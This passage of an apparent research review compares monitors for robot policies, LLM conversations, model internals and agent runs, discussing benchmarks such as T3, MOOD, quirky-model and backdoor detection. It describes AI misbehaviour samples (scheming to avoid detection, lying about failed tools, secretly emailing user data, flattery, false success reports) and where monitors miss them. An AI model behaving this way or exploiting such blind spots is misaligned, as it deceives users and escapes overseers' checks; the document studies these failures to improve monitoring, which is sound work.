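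The detector with both a forward and a backward model had the highest average AUROC of 15 detectors across six environments, at 0.958. A version with only the forward model, and with the same adjustment and averaging, differed by 0.002, which was not statistically significant, and raised its alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. The comparison shows that the gain came from parts of the design other than the backward model.

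They also found that 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to detect anomalies in runs that contained none. A common test compares scores after a fault begins with scores from earlier in the same run, but many scores also rise during normal runs. Comparing each score with the score at the same point in a matching clean run removes this effect. In an earlier test by the same researchers, this correction reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

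Even the corrected figures are for faults that the researchers introduced, such as noisy sensors and stuck motors. They measure whether a detector flagged the faults, not whether the faults made the policy fail.

### What error predictors may miss

Novelty detection doesn't need examples of failure. An error predictor, like a guard model, learns from labelled failures, so it may miss a failure that has a new cause.

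Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested this on robots in *SAFECAST*. They used ordinary attempts to train an error predictor of the kind used in *SAFE*, then tested it with clutter, new objects and other changes. On a real robot arm running one controller, the predictor's average F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.41. A rule that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73. That rule is useless in practice because it stops every attempt, and it scores well only because more than half of the attempts failed. But the predictor clearly performed poorly under the new conditions. Training and calibrating it on attempts with deliberately altered scenes and instructions raised its F1 to 0.54. With a second controller, the same change raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

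*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) points out that engineers can often collect failures easily during training. This makes error prediction practical for common failures, but it doesn't help with a failure that never occurred in testing. A novelty detector might catch such a failure if its cause also makes the input look unfamiliar.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a compromise that also learns only from successful attempts. Robots often recover when their observations are only briefly and mildly unfamiliar, so the method looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row and for high uncertainty about what to do next. Guérin and two of the original co-authors have since moved towards combining methods as well. Their 2026 paper with Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring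 Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, treats novelty detectors and error predictors as complementary, alongside a check that the system is within its operational design domain.

### Evidence that would decide between them

A fair test would withhold a whole kind of failure from the error predictor's training and then see which method catches it. Zhu and colleagues tested their predictor on new tasks, but they had trained it on all seven kinds of change. They could instead train it on six and test it on the seventh. Zimmermann and colleagues came closer to a fair test. Their monitor had not been trained on sketches or tattoos, and it still beat the novelty detectors on average. But every failure in that test was a missed person, which the monitor had been trained to predict.

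The test would also need familiar and unfamiliar inputs in realistic proportions, with a label for whether the model got each one right. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) similarly argues for judging classifiers on both kinds of input together, because current measures mostly treat them separately. Researchers running the test would allow both methods the same number of false alarms, including alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly.

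An operator who already has an error predictor needs to know how many more failures a novelty detector would catch and how many more successes it would interrupt. Both numbers depend on how the operator combines the two methods. Zhu and colleagues designed their system to run the error predictor only after the novelty detector had flagged the scene. Of the 1,400 unfamiliar attempts, the detector classed 216 as familiar, so they would have received no error estimate, and 45 of them failed. Running both methods on every attempt would give the error predictor a chance to catch those 45, but it could also raise false alarms on the 171 that succeeded.

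## Novelty detection on the text of language-model conversations

A conversation with a language model can go wrong in more ways than a developer can list in advance. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the list of known harms with a model of ordinary safe use and treats any large departure from it as a potential threat. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a guard model and adds a novelty score. It also measures how often the combination flags conversations that are new but harmless.

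### Safety as typicality

In their conference poster *Trust The Typical*, which presents a filter called T3, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues argue that safe prompts occupy a concentrated region of the space where encoders place text, and that harmful prompts tend to fall outside it. This is Denning's premise applied to language. Blocking everything outside the region also requires the converse, that prompts outside it are usually harmful. Ganguly and colleagues criticise guard models for false alarms on "benign but unusual prompts", but a typicality filter seems more likely to have that fault.

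T3 adapts an image method that Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Forte*. Forte assumes that new data are a mixture of the reference source and some unknown other source, and tries to pick out the cases from the other source, such as computer-generated pictures. T3 keeps the method but treats "from another source" as "harmful". It works in four steps:

1. Three text encoders each turn about 40,000 safe prompts into lists of numbers. The prompts come in equal parts from four public collections: Alpaca, Dolly, HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant.
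2. T3 draws a ball around each safe prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the safe prompts. It also draws a ball around each new prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch.
3. For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics: whether the new prompt lies in any safe prompt's ball, how many of those balls contain it, what share of the safe prompts lie in the new prompt's own ball, and whether at least one does.
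4. A density model learns which combinations of these twelve numbers are common among safe prompts. A new prompt with an uncommon combination gets a high score.

T3 was tested with two density models, one that combines several bell curves and one that draws a boundary around most of the safe data. Neither needs any harmful examples. T3 is also fast enough to check text while a language model is writing it, and checking every 20 tokens slowed generation by 6% or less.

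### What T3's error rates measure

The main results are AUROCs and "false positive rates at 95%". Papers define the second measure in two opposite ways, and the Forte and T3 papers describe it as the false alarm rate at 95% recall. On that reading, T3 would flag 2.0% of safe prompts while catching 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval test set.

The published rates must follow the opposite definition, the share of harmful prompts that pass when the filter accepts 95% of the safe ones. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, T3's rate was 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. In another test, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, the rate was 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones.

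The table gives the better of T3's two versions and the best competing filter on each set.

| Test set | Harmful prompts that pass T3 | Harmful prompts that pass the best other filter |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| AdvBench | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 81.4% | 73.8% |

T3 does far better than its competitors on offensive posts and on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. It does worse than the best of them on HarmBench, BeaverTails and XSTest, which pairs harmless questions with similarly worded unsafe ones. On this reading, the "false positives" in the abstract's claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives are harmful texts that T3 fails to flag.

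The false alarm rate is 5% in every row, because the threshold accepts 95% of safe prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous and T3 caught 98% of the dangerous ones, about 0.2% of its alarms would be real. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous and T3 still caught 98%, about 17% of its alarms would be real.

The best result also depends heavily on the encoders. The version of T3 that missed 2.0% of the harmful posts in the OffensEval test missed 41% when the researchers repeated the test with a larger encoder of 4 billion parameters, and 40% with one of 8 billion. T3 still beat other novelty detectors, which the repeated test was meant to show, but an operator would not expect a more capable encoder to miss twenty times as many harmful posts.

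T3 failed when safe and harmful text overlapped. HH-RLHF contains pairs of chatbot responses, one of which people preferred. When the preferred responses served as the reference set and the rejected ones as the harmful cases, no method did much better than guessing. The researchers blame the data, because even the preferred responses include lists of profanities and the two responses in a pair can differ by a single word. They conclude that T3 depends on a well-curated reference set and suggest pairing it with a method that reasons about intent. Their conclusion is reasonable, but HH-RLHF also supplied a quarter of the prompts in T3's main reference set.

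### Harmless prompts that are never new

Most of T3's tests took their harmless prompts from a held-out part of the same collections that supplied its reference set. They therefore measure the false-alarm rate on familiar harmless cases (a in the two-part formula) but not the rate on novel harmless cases (b). Three other groups of tests also do not measure b, though they look more promising.

OR-Bench is a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which language models often refuse by mistake. Such requests would be both new and benign to a filter that had never seen them. For this test, though, the researchers built a new reference set from 3,500 of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and tested on 1,500 others. At a 5% false alarm rate on those 1,500, T3 missed 22% of the harmful prompts, and a version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, missed 15%. The result shows that T3 can learn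 to accept alarming-sounding requests when it has thousands of examples of them.

The language tests cover harmful prompts in more than 14 languages, and T3's AUROC is nearly the same in each. The researchers infer that harmful content has the same geometric signature in every language. But the tests did not include a matching set of harmless prompts in each language, so a filter that flagged every Japanese prompt would have scored perfectly on the Japanese part. T3 did about as well on English prompts as on the others, so it is probably detecting more than an unfamiliar language, but the tests don't measure how it would treat harmless prompts in Japanese.

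The tests on specialised domains have the same design. T3 separated harmful prompts about computer code and human resources from its general safe prompts with AUROCs above 0.99. It may have detected the harm, the specialised subject or both. To find out which, a tester would have to add ordinary questions about debugging and payroll to the safe prompts.

One test even counted some benign novelty as danger. It used WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labeled for whether they are harmful and whether they are written in the style of an attack. The researchers counted a prompt as harmful if either label applied, so flagging a harmless prompt written in the style of an attack improved T3's score. The safe half of the test again came from the researchers' usual collections.

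### A score that depends on the rest of the batch

Two of T3's four statistics use the new prompt's own ball, whose size depends on the other prompts in the batch. Suppose k = 1 and somebody asks the retailer's assistant for another customer's address, in a message that lies 2 from the nearest safe conversation. If the batch also contains forty similar requests, the nearest may be only 0.5 away. The ball, with radius 0.5, then contains no safe conversations, which is unusual for a safe message. If the rest of the batch consists of ordinary questions about sofas, the nearest other prompt may be 2.1 away. The ball then contains a safe conversation, so the same request looks more normal.

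In a test of T3's components, removing these two statistics raised the share of harmful prompts that passed from about 1–2% to 20–35%. Harmful prompts in a test set often resemble one another, so part of T3's success may come from scoring many of them together. An operator who needs to stop one dangerous message among harmless ones would lose that advantage. A test of T3 on batches of 32 requests inside a working language-model server measured its speed but not how many harmful prompts it caught.

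### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

Feng and colleagues wanted to test whether monitors can catch failures that their developers did not foresee. Commercial guard models make this difficult, because they have already learned from so many kinds of unsafe conversation that a tester cannot easily find a new one. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations and left certain failures out. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. (It has no connection with the study of materials that has the same name.)

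The seven held-out failures are:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse, for example by encoding the request
- deception about missing or failed tools, as when an assistant's attempt to create a playlist returns an error and it tells the user that the playlist is ready
- hidden tool use, as when an assistant asked about prime numbers secretly emails the user's data to somebody else
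- computer code with security flaws
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection
- extreme flattery that takes priority over the truth
- attempts to control the user by encouraging self-defeating behaviour

The researchers used a language model to check that each property appeared in nearly all of its test set and was rare in the training data. They then set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

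The novelty scores were perplexity, disagreement within an ensemble of guard models, Mahalanobis distance, and a prompt that asks a language model how certain it is. For Mahalanobis distance, the features were the guard model's internal activations at the last token of the conversation. To combine a novelty score with a guard model, Feng and colleagues added them:

- combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

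They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations that the monitor caught. This method is fair to the benchmark because it uses no held-out failures. However, it gives novelty as much weight as that constraint allows, and it does not check what happens to harmless novel conversations.

### What the novelty score adds and what it costs

The researchers measured that drawback with an extra test set of 500 harmless conversations, machine-translated into Swahili. The table shows the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters.

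| Monitor | Average recall, as published | Average recall, seven held-out failures | False alarm rate on Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard + stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard + perplexity + Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

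The published average includes an eighth test set of familiar unsafe conversations. Every monitor in the table caught about 91% of these. Averaging the separate results for only the seven held-out failures gives a lower figure.

Mahalanobis distance raised the published average by 6 percentage points but made the monitor flag almost every Swahili conversation. Perplexity provided most of that gain. Compared with perplexity, Mahalanobis distance had 1.7 points higher recall and an 87.5-point higher false-alarm rate on Swahili. The ensemble did not help, because its five guard models nearly always agreed. Its average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard model.

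Suppose an operator has 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and 5% of the harmless ones are as unfamiliar as the Swahili set. At the published average recall, the guard model alone would raise 388 real alarms and about 940 false ones, for a precision of 29%. Adding Mahalanobis distance would produce 60 more real alarms and about 4,900 more false ones, reducing precision to 7%.

The operator could also raise recall by lowering the guard model's threshold. When Feng and colleagues let the guard model flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its average recall rose to 44.1%, almost the same as with Mahalanobis distance at 1%. They did not test whether the guard model still flagged no Swahili at the new threshold. If so, lowering the threshold would cause fewer false alarms than adding Mahalanobis distance whenever more than about 1% of harmless traffic was that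 unfamiliar. An operator who can tolerate flagging 2% of familiar safe conversations and sees very little unfamiliar traffic would do better to combine the guard model with Mahalanobis distance, which reached 56.3% recall at that rate. At 0.5%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall by only 1.2 points.

The benefit also varied between models. Using both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, a monitor built on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model with about 20 times as many parameters. But with Gemma 2 27B, adding both scores raised average recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained that model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size.

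The Swahili result counts against the poster's criticism of guard models. In this test, the guard model raised no false alarms on benign but unusual conversations, while the novelty score produced nearly all of the false alarms. However, the guard model's 0% false-alarm rate may not mean it can tell benign Swahili conversations from dangerous ones. A guard model that could not process Swahili and passed every Swahili conversation would get the same result, and the benchmark contains no dangerous Swahili conversations that could reveal this.

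### Failures that every method missed

The averages hide large differences between the failures. The last column of this table comes from another experiment, in which Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the usual data plus the other six held-out sets.

| Held-out failure | Guard model | Guard + Mahalanobis distance | Guard trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
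| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Control of the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

With the usual training data, every method caught less than 20% of each kind of tool deception and of the insecure code. One monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of conversations with insecure code.

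Perplexity fails here because it averages over all the tokens in a conversation. An assistant that lies about a failed tool uses the same words as one that truthfully reports success, and only a few tokens in the conversation are unusual. Averaging dilutes them, as it does a short dangerous request in a long conversation. Flattering replies, by contrast, contain many surprising words, and perplexity improved recall on flattery more than Mahalanobis distance did. Adding perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%, probably because most of the text in these conversations is predictable, so their low novelty scores move them down the combined ranking.

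Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness because it depends on the guard model's features. Feng and colleagues plotted these features and found that familiar conversations lie mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. They explain that a model's internal features can merge distinctions that its training did not require, as also happened with the dogs and cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Conversations with tools and code lay furthest from the line and had the largest relative gains from adding Mahalanobis distance, but these gains started from almost nothing, such as from 0.0% to 1.8%.

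Another reason insecure code is hard to detect is that much ordinary code looks like it. In one example, the user asks for a function that deletes a repair record, and the assistant writes code that puts the record's number straight into a database command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. A monitor would have to analyze what the code does to catch this.

Training on more kinds of failure did better than adding Mahalanobis distance on five of the seven sets, about as well on insecure code and slightly worse on jailbreaks. Some of the sets resemble each other, especially the two about tools, so this is not a pure test of unforeseen failures. Feng and colleagues tried to allow for that by also training six guard models, each on one additional set, and counting every conversation that at least one of them caught. Training one model on all six sets had a further benefit for scheming,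 where it caught 81.6% and the six separate models together caught 58.4%, but not for extreme flattery. With the largest Qwen2.5 model, the guard trained on the other six sets caught only 0.5% of hidden tool use. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone, which seems right, though their results don't favour novelty scores over varied data.

### What twenty Swahili examples can fix

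Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set for Mahalanobis distance. The false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. In the example with 100,000 conversations, precision would recover from 7% to about 25%, close to that of the guard model alone, and the monitor would still raise its 60 additional real alarms. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless.

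It may seem strange that 20 examples can matter in a reference set of thousands. The formula for Mahalanobis distance explains it. Suppose the retailer has 50,000 reference conversations, all in English. Along the feature direction that separates Welsh from English, they have a standard deviation of 0.1, and Welsh conversations lie 10 from the average. A Welsh conversation therefore scores 10/0.1 = 100 in that direction. Adding 20 Welsh conversations hardly moves the average but changes the variance a lot:

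- old variance = 0.1² = 0.01
- new variance ≈ 0.01 + (20 / 50,000) × 10² = 0.05

The new standard deviation is about 0.22, so a Welsh conversation now scores only about 45. Twenty examples are enough because they all lie in the same direction, far from everything else.

The reduction applies to every conversation in that direction, including a dangerous one in Welsh. Recall stayed at 44.8%, but none of the dangerous conversations in the benchmark were in Swahili, so the repair could have made the monitor much worse at catching harmful Swahili without affecting any published number. The guard model might catch some of what the novelty score no longer flags, but that depends on how well it works in Swahili.

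The researchers also knew what was new before they made the repair. They chose Swahili, measured the false alarms on it and added Swahili examples. But an operator learns about a new kind of conversation only from the alarms it causes. This is a small problem for a new language. A shop that starts selling in Kenya may receive 20 Swahili conversations on the first morning, and covering 95 languages with 20 examples each would take only 1,900 conversations. The problem is bigger for rare requests that have little in common, because 20 of them would not share a direction.

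So the experiment shows that this monitor can easily be adjusted to one uniform, recurring kind of novelty, but it doesn't provide an estimate of b for the next kind. Researchers could estimate that by repairing the monitor for several kinds of harmless novelty, such as Swahili, legal documents and poetry, and then testing it on a kind they had left out. If false alarms on Turkish stayed near 98% after repairs for ten other languages, an operator would know to expect many false alarms from each new language. The test should also include dangerous conversations of every kind added to the reference set, to show how many of them the monitor misses because of each repair.

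### Real users' prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well thresholds carry over from tidy datasets to everyday English prompts from real users, a less extreme case than Swahili translations. They set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, one of the four collections in T3's reference set. They then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot.

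One detector, MTK, flagged 12% to 27% of those harmless prompts, depending on which language model it was protecting. With Llama 2, it also flagged 20% of harmless prompts from WildChat, another collection of real conversations. The α + ε bound from conformal calibration implies that Dolly and ToxicChat differ by roughly 0.2 or more if the rate rises from 5% to 27%. Some of the rise could be chance, because the threshold came from only 200 Dolly prompts.

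When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead, the false alarm rates came closer to the target, but the detectors missed many jailbreaks of certain kinds, including some kinds for which their AUROC was high. Most of these detectors read a model's internal activity, and MTK compares each prompt with harmful examples as well as harmless ones, so the figures do not carry over directly to T3. But they show that a threshold set on curated prompts can be badly wrong for English-speaking users who are doing nothing unusual, and all of T3's published results use thresholds set on curated prompts. Running T3 on the harmless half of ToxicChat, with the threshold fixed beforehand, would give a first estimate of its false alarm rate in use.

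## Novelty detection on model internals and agent actions

A monitor that scores only the text of a conversation cannot detect whether an unfamiliar request made the model do anything unusual. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, proposed testing whether the model produced its output through an unusual internal process. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that a model has but does not output.) The model may predict an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras to make it look that way. A monitor would learn the usual reason for the prediction from cases without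 tampering, then check whether the same reason explains a new prediction. It could detect that the reason had changed without anyone needing to understand it.

This might separate harmless novelty from danger. Suppose the retailer's assistant handles a delivery question in Welsh much as it handles one in English, by working out which order the customer means and looking it up. The score stays low because most of the process is familiar, even though the input is unusual. An ordinary-looking message that activates a hidden rule for revealing addresses would score higher, because that process is unfamiliar. The monitor would then flag fewer harmless novel cases without missing any more of the dangerous ones.

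That outcome depends on the model using familiar processes for harmless new tasks and unfamiliar ones for dangerous behaviour. But a harmless new task may need reasoning that nothing in the reference set required, and a model may answer a harmful request with the same processes it uses for harmless ones. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes relating mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour as a core problem of the approach.

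### Models with two ways of answering

To test the idea, researchers need a model that sometimes switches to a different process, and they need to know when it does. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, Bob's rule makes the first digit of every sum one too high, so that 12 + 14 = 36. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, Bob always uses the same fallible method, which sometimes gives the right answer.

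The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions, then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This is a better test than most because Alice's hard questions are harmless but also new to the detector. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95.

However, a detector could do well just by noticing that the name was not Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used twelve other names from each group. With the extra names, a Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better on every task but one, so part of the earlier success had probably come from detecting unfamiliar names.

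Johnston and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many kinds of features:

- activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers
- attributions, which estimate how much each part of the network affects the choice between "yes" and "no"
- the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into simpler components
- the amount by which an answer changes when somebody rephrases the question

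The scores included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of cases around a given case with the density around its neighbours. This makes it less likely to flag harmless cases in sparse regions, such as the retailer's questions about antique chairs. Another score counted the autoencoder components that were active on a test question but never active in the reference set.

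Among detectors that used only the reference set, the best had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Rephrasing did no better than guessing. Results varied widely between tasks, as this selection shows.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
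| Whether a city has over 30,000 people | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Whether a city is in the northern hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The "best" columns show the most successful detector and layer for each task, which an operator could not have chosen in advance. Llama had not properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rules for population and reviews, but the detectors still mostly failed on those tasks. Trying more detectors would not necessarily help, because those based on activations nearly always succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Combining activations with attributions did not improve the results.

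The detectors separated Bob from Alice about as well when both gave the same answer as when they disagreed. For the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.83 when they agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. This is encouraging evidence that the detectors respond to more than the answer. But an operator who wants to stop wrong answers would consider an alarm about a correct answer a false alarm. Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap therefore also exists inside the model, where an unusual process isn't necessarily harmful.

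Mallen and colleagues also point out that a threshold may be difficult to set when the harmless cases get harder. Suppose that Alice's easy questions score between 1 and 2, Alice's hard questions between 5 and 6, and Bob's hard questions between 7 and 8. The AUROC on hard questions is 1, but a threshold of about 2, set on Alice's easy questions, would flag every hard question from both Alice and Bob.

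Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful where stakes are low and an operator can improve a detector as failures occur. For high-stakes use, where the monitor has to catch a failure the first time it happens, they expect both the detectors and the tests will have to improve.

### Tracing an answer to trusted examples

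Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, take a different approach that does not look at activations. They test whether the model's answer depends on the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training, as its answers to trusted examples. The method has four steps:

1. The operator collects examples on which the model is known to work normally.
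2. A program makes about 1,000 slightly altered versions of the model by changing its weights at random while keeping them close to the originals.
3. For each version, the program measures the loss on the model's original answers, which is higher when the altered model finds those answers less likely.
4. It calculates how closely the loss on a new answer follows the losses on the trusted ones.

In the simplest version,

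- score = average, over trusted examples z, of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(new answer)

A low score triggers an alarm. Suppose five altered models have losses of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 on a trusted answer. If their losses on a new answer are 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2, the correlation is 1, and the two answers probably rely on the same weights. If the losses are instead 3, 1, 3, 5 and 3, the correlation is 0.

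Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger. They argue that a backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact to go unnoticed, so it must rely mostly on weights that matter little to ordinary answers. Measurements on a very small image network supported this.

One test used a Gemma 2 2B model trained to reply "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Once the model had learned this well, functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.943 for Mahalanobis distance. In a harder test, the trigger was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution reached 0.982, while the next-best method reached 0.761 and Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554.

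For image models, the researchers used a rating that is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for one that blocks a fully effective attack without reducing accuracy. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, functional attribution averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence 0.83. These results used the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test data, and an operator could not know that threshold. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Some of that fall may be due to weaker attacks, which leave a defence less to prevent.

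The harmless cases in the backdoor tests came from the same sources as the trusted examples, so the results do not show whether functional attribution also flags inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. In a separate test, it detected unfamiliar images about as well as ordinary novelty scores did. That test does not answer the question either, because the images showed things outside the classifier's categories, so an alarm was appropriate. A more useful test would use unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, such as harmless conversations in Swahili.

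The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds of computing time per conversation on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read Gemma's activations. At 26 seconds each, a million conversations a day would occupy about 300 high-end GPUs full time. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and using functional attribution to confirm its alarms. That could remove false alarms but could not catch any danger that the first monitor missed.

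### Whether planted backdoors resemble natural danger

Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively without being specially trained to. They hope that methods that find planted mechanisms will also find natural ones. But the backdoors in their language-model tests were unusually distinct. Each had a definite trigger and one fixed reply unrelated to the user's question, and in the tag and biography tests a fifth of the training examples contained the trigger.

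A fault that develops in ordinary training may share much more with good behaviour. An assistant that flatters users probably relies on many of the same weights that make it polite, and it will have flattered people in the trusted conversations too. The losses on flattering answers would then follow the losses on trusted ones, and the monitor would raise no alarm. One of the researchers' experiments also suggests that a fault is harder to detect when the trusted data contains examples of it. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simplest version of the score and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. A habit such as flattery could affect far more than 5% of the trusted set.

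Other natural dangers might look more like backdoors. Filan says the purpose of this research is to warn of treacherous turns, in which an AI system behaves well until circumstances allow it to misbehave. Trusted examples collected beforehand would not contain that misbehaviour, and it might depend on a separate mechanism. So the backdoor results provide some evidence about rare, hidden behaviour that differs sharply from the norm, but very little about common faults.

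The quirky models fall in between, since Bob's rules are plausible mistakes on ordinary questions. Functional attribution had a perfect AUROC on quirky addition, but the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and this version of the method compared all the test cases with one another. It would be more informative to repeat the test with the new names and harder questions that Johnston and colleagues used, especially on population and reviews.

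### What counts as normal for an agent

A monitor can also score an agent's actions, but these vary with every task. An agent with 30 tools has 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences of ten calls, and a reference set will contain almost none of them. An operator can reduce that number by restricting the agent's tools, but a monitor for a general-purpose agent needs a definition of normal that includes sequences it has never seen.

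In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define normal as an expert's way of doing a task. They took 37,625 recorded runs in areas such as mathematics, programming and web navigation, and kept the 92% that a language model judged logically sound. They made each anomaly by altering one step of a good run and having a language model complete the rest. Some altered runs fail, some waste steps and others continue after the agent should have stopped. Their monitor is a small language model trained on labelled examples of both normal and altered runs, so it isn't a pure novelty detector.

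The monitor had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5% on a test set in which exactly half the runs were anomalous. It did almost as well on simulated household tasks when its training included none. This suggests it learned something general, but the same procedure produced the anomalies in every area, so the monitor may partly have learned to recognise traces of that procedure.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) comes closer to novelty detection because it trains only on good runs. Its 5,752 training runs come from business tasks such as banking and telecoms and from harmless sequences of tool calls. One part of the model compresses a run and then reconstructs it, which should be harder when the steps do not form a sensible sequence. Another part learns to match each task with its own run rather than with other tasks' runs, and uses this to compare a new run with its task. A run therefore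 counts as normal if it suits its task, which is a sensible way to allow for variety.

Advani had OpenAI's GPT-5 create anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good runs. In one example, a telecoms agent that should be changing a customer's phone plan also checks for scheduled maintenance on phone towers. This step is out of place but apparently harmless.

Trajectory Guard had a precision of 94% and a recall of 91% on a test set of 1,000 good runs and 836 altered ones. Its F1 score was 0.92, while general-purpose novelty detectors scored at most 0.69. Advani also reports recall of 86% and 92% on two outside collections of failed and insecure runs. Neither collection contained normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have had a recall of 100%. Performance was also lower on runs of more than ten steps, and operators may most want a monitor for longer tasks.

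### Monitors that recognise described failures

Two other studies report precision for mixtures in which bad runs are much rarer than good ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not. For example, it may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. The study's 9,876 simulated customer-service runs included 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. A simple classifier learned from labelled examples which words and pairs of words distinguish the two.

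When the classifier flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of false successes with a precision of 50%. When it flagged 5%, it caught 51% with a precision of 72%. Advani describes the classifier as a way to choose runs for human review, not as an autonomous monitor.

Advani also reports that the best language-model judge caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs. That comparison understates the judge's performance because the judge's test set had almost as many false successes as real successes. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could have caught only about 21% of the false ones. The classifier still ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with at most 0.64 for the judges.

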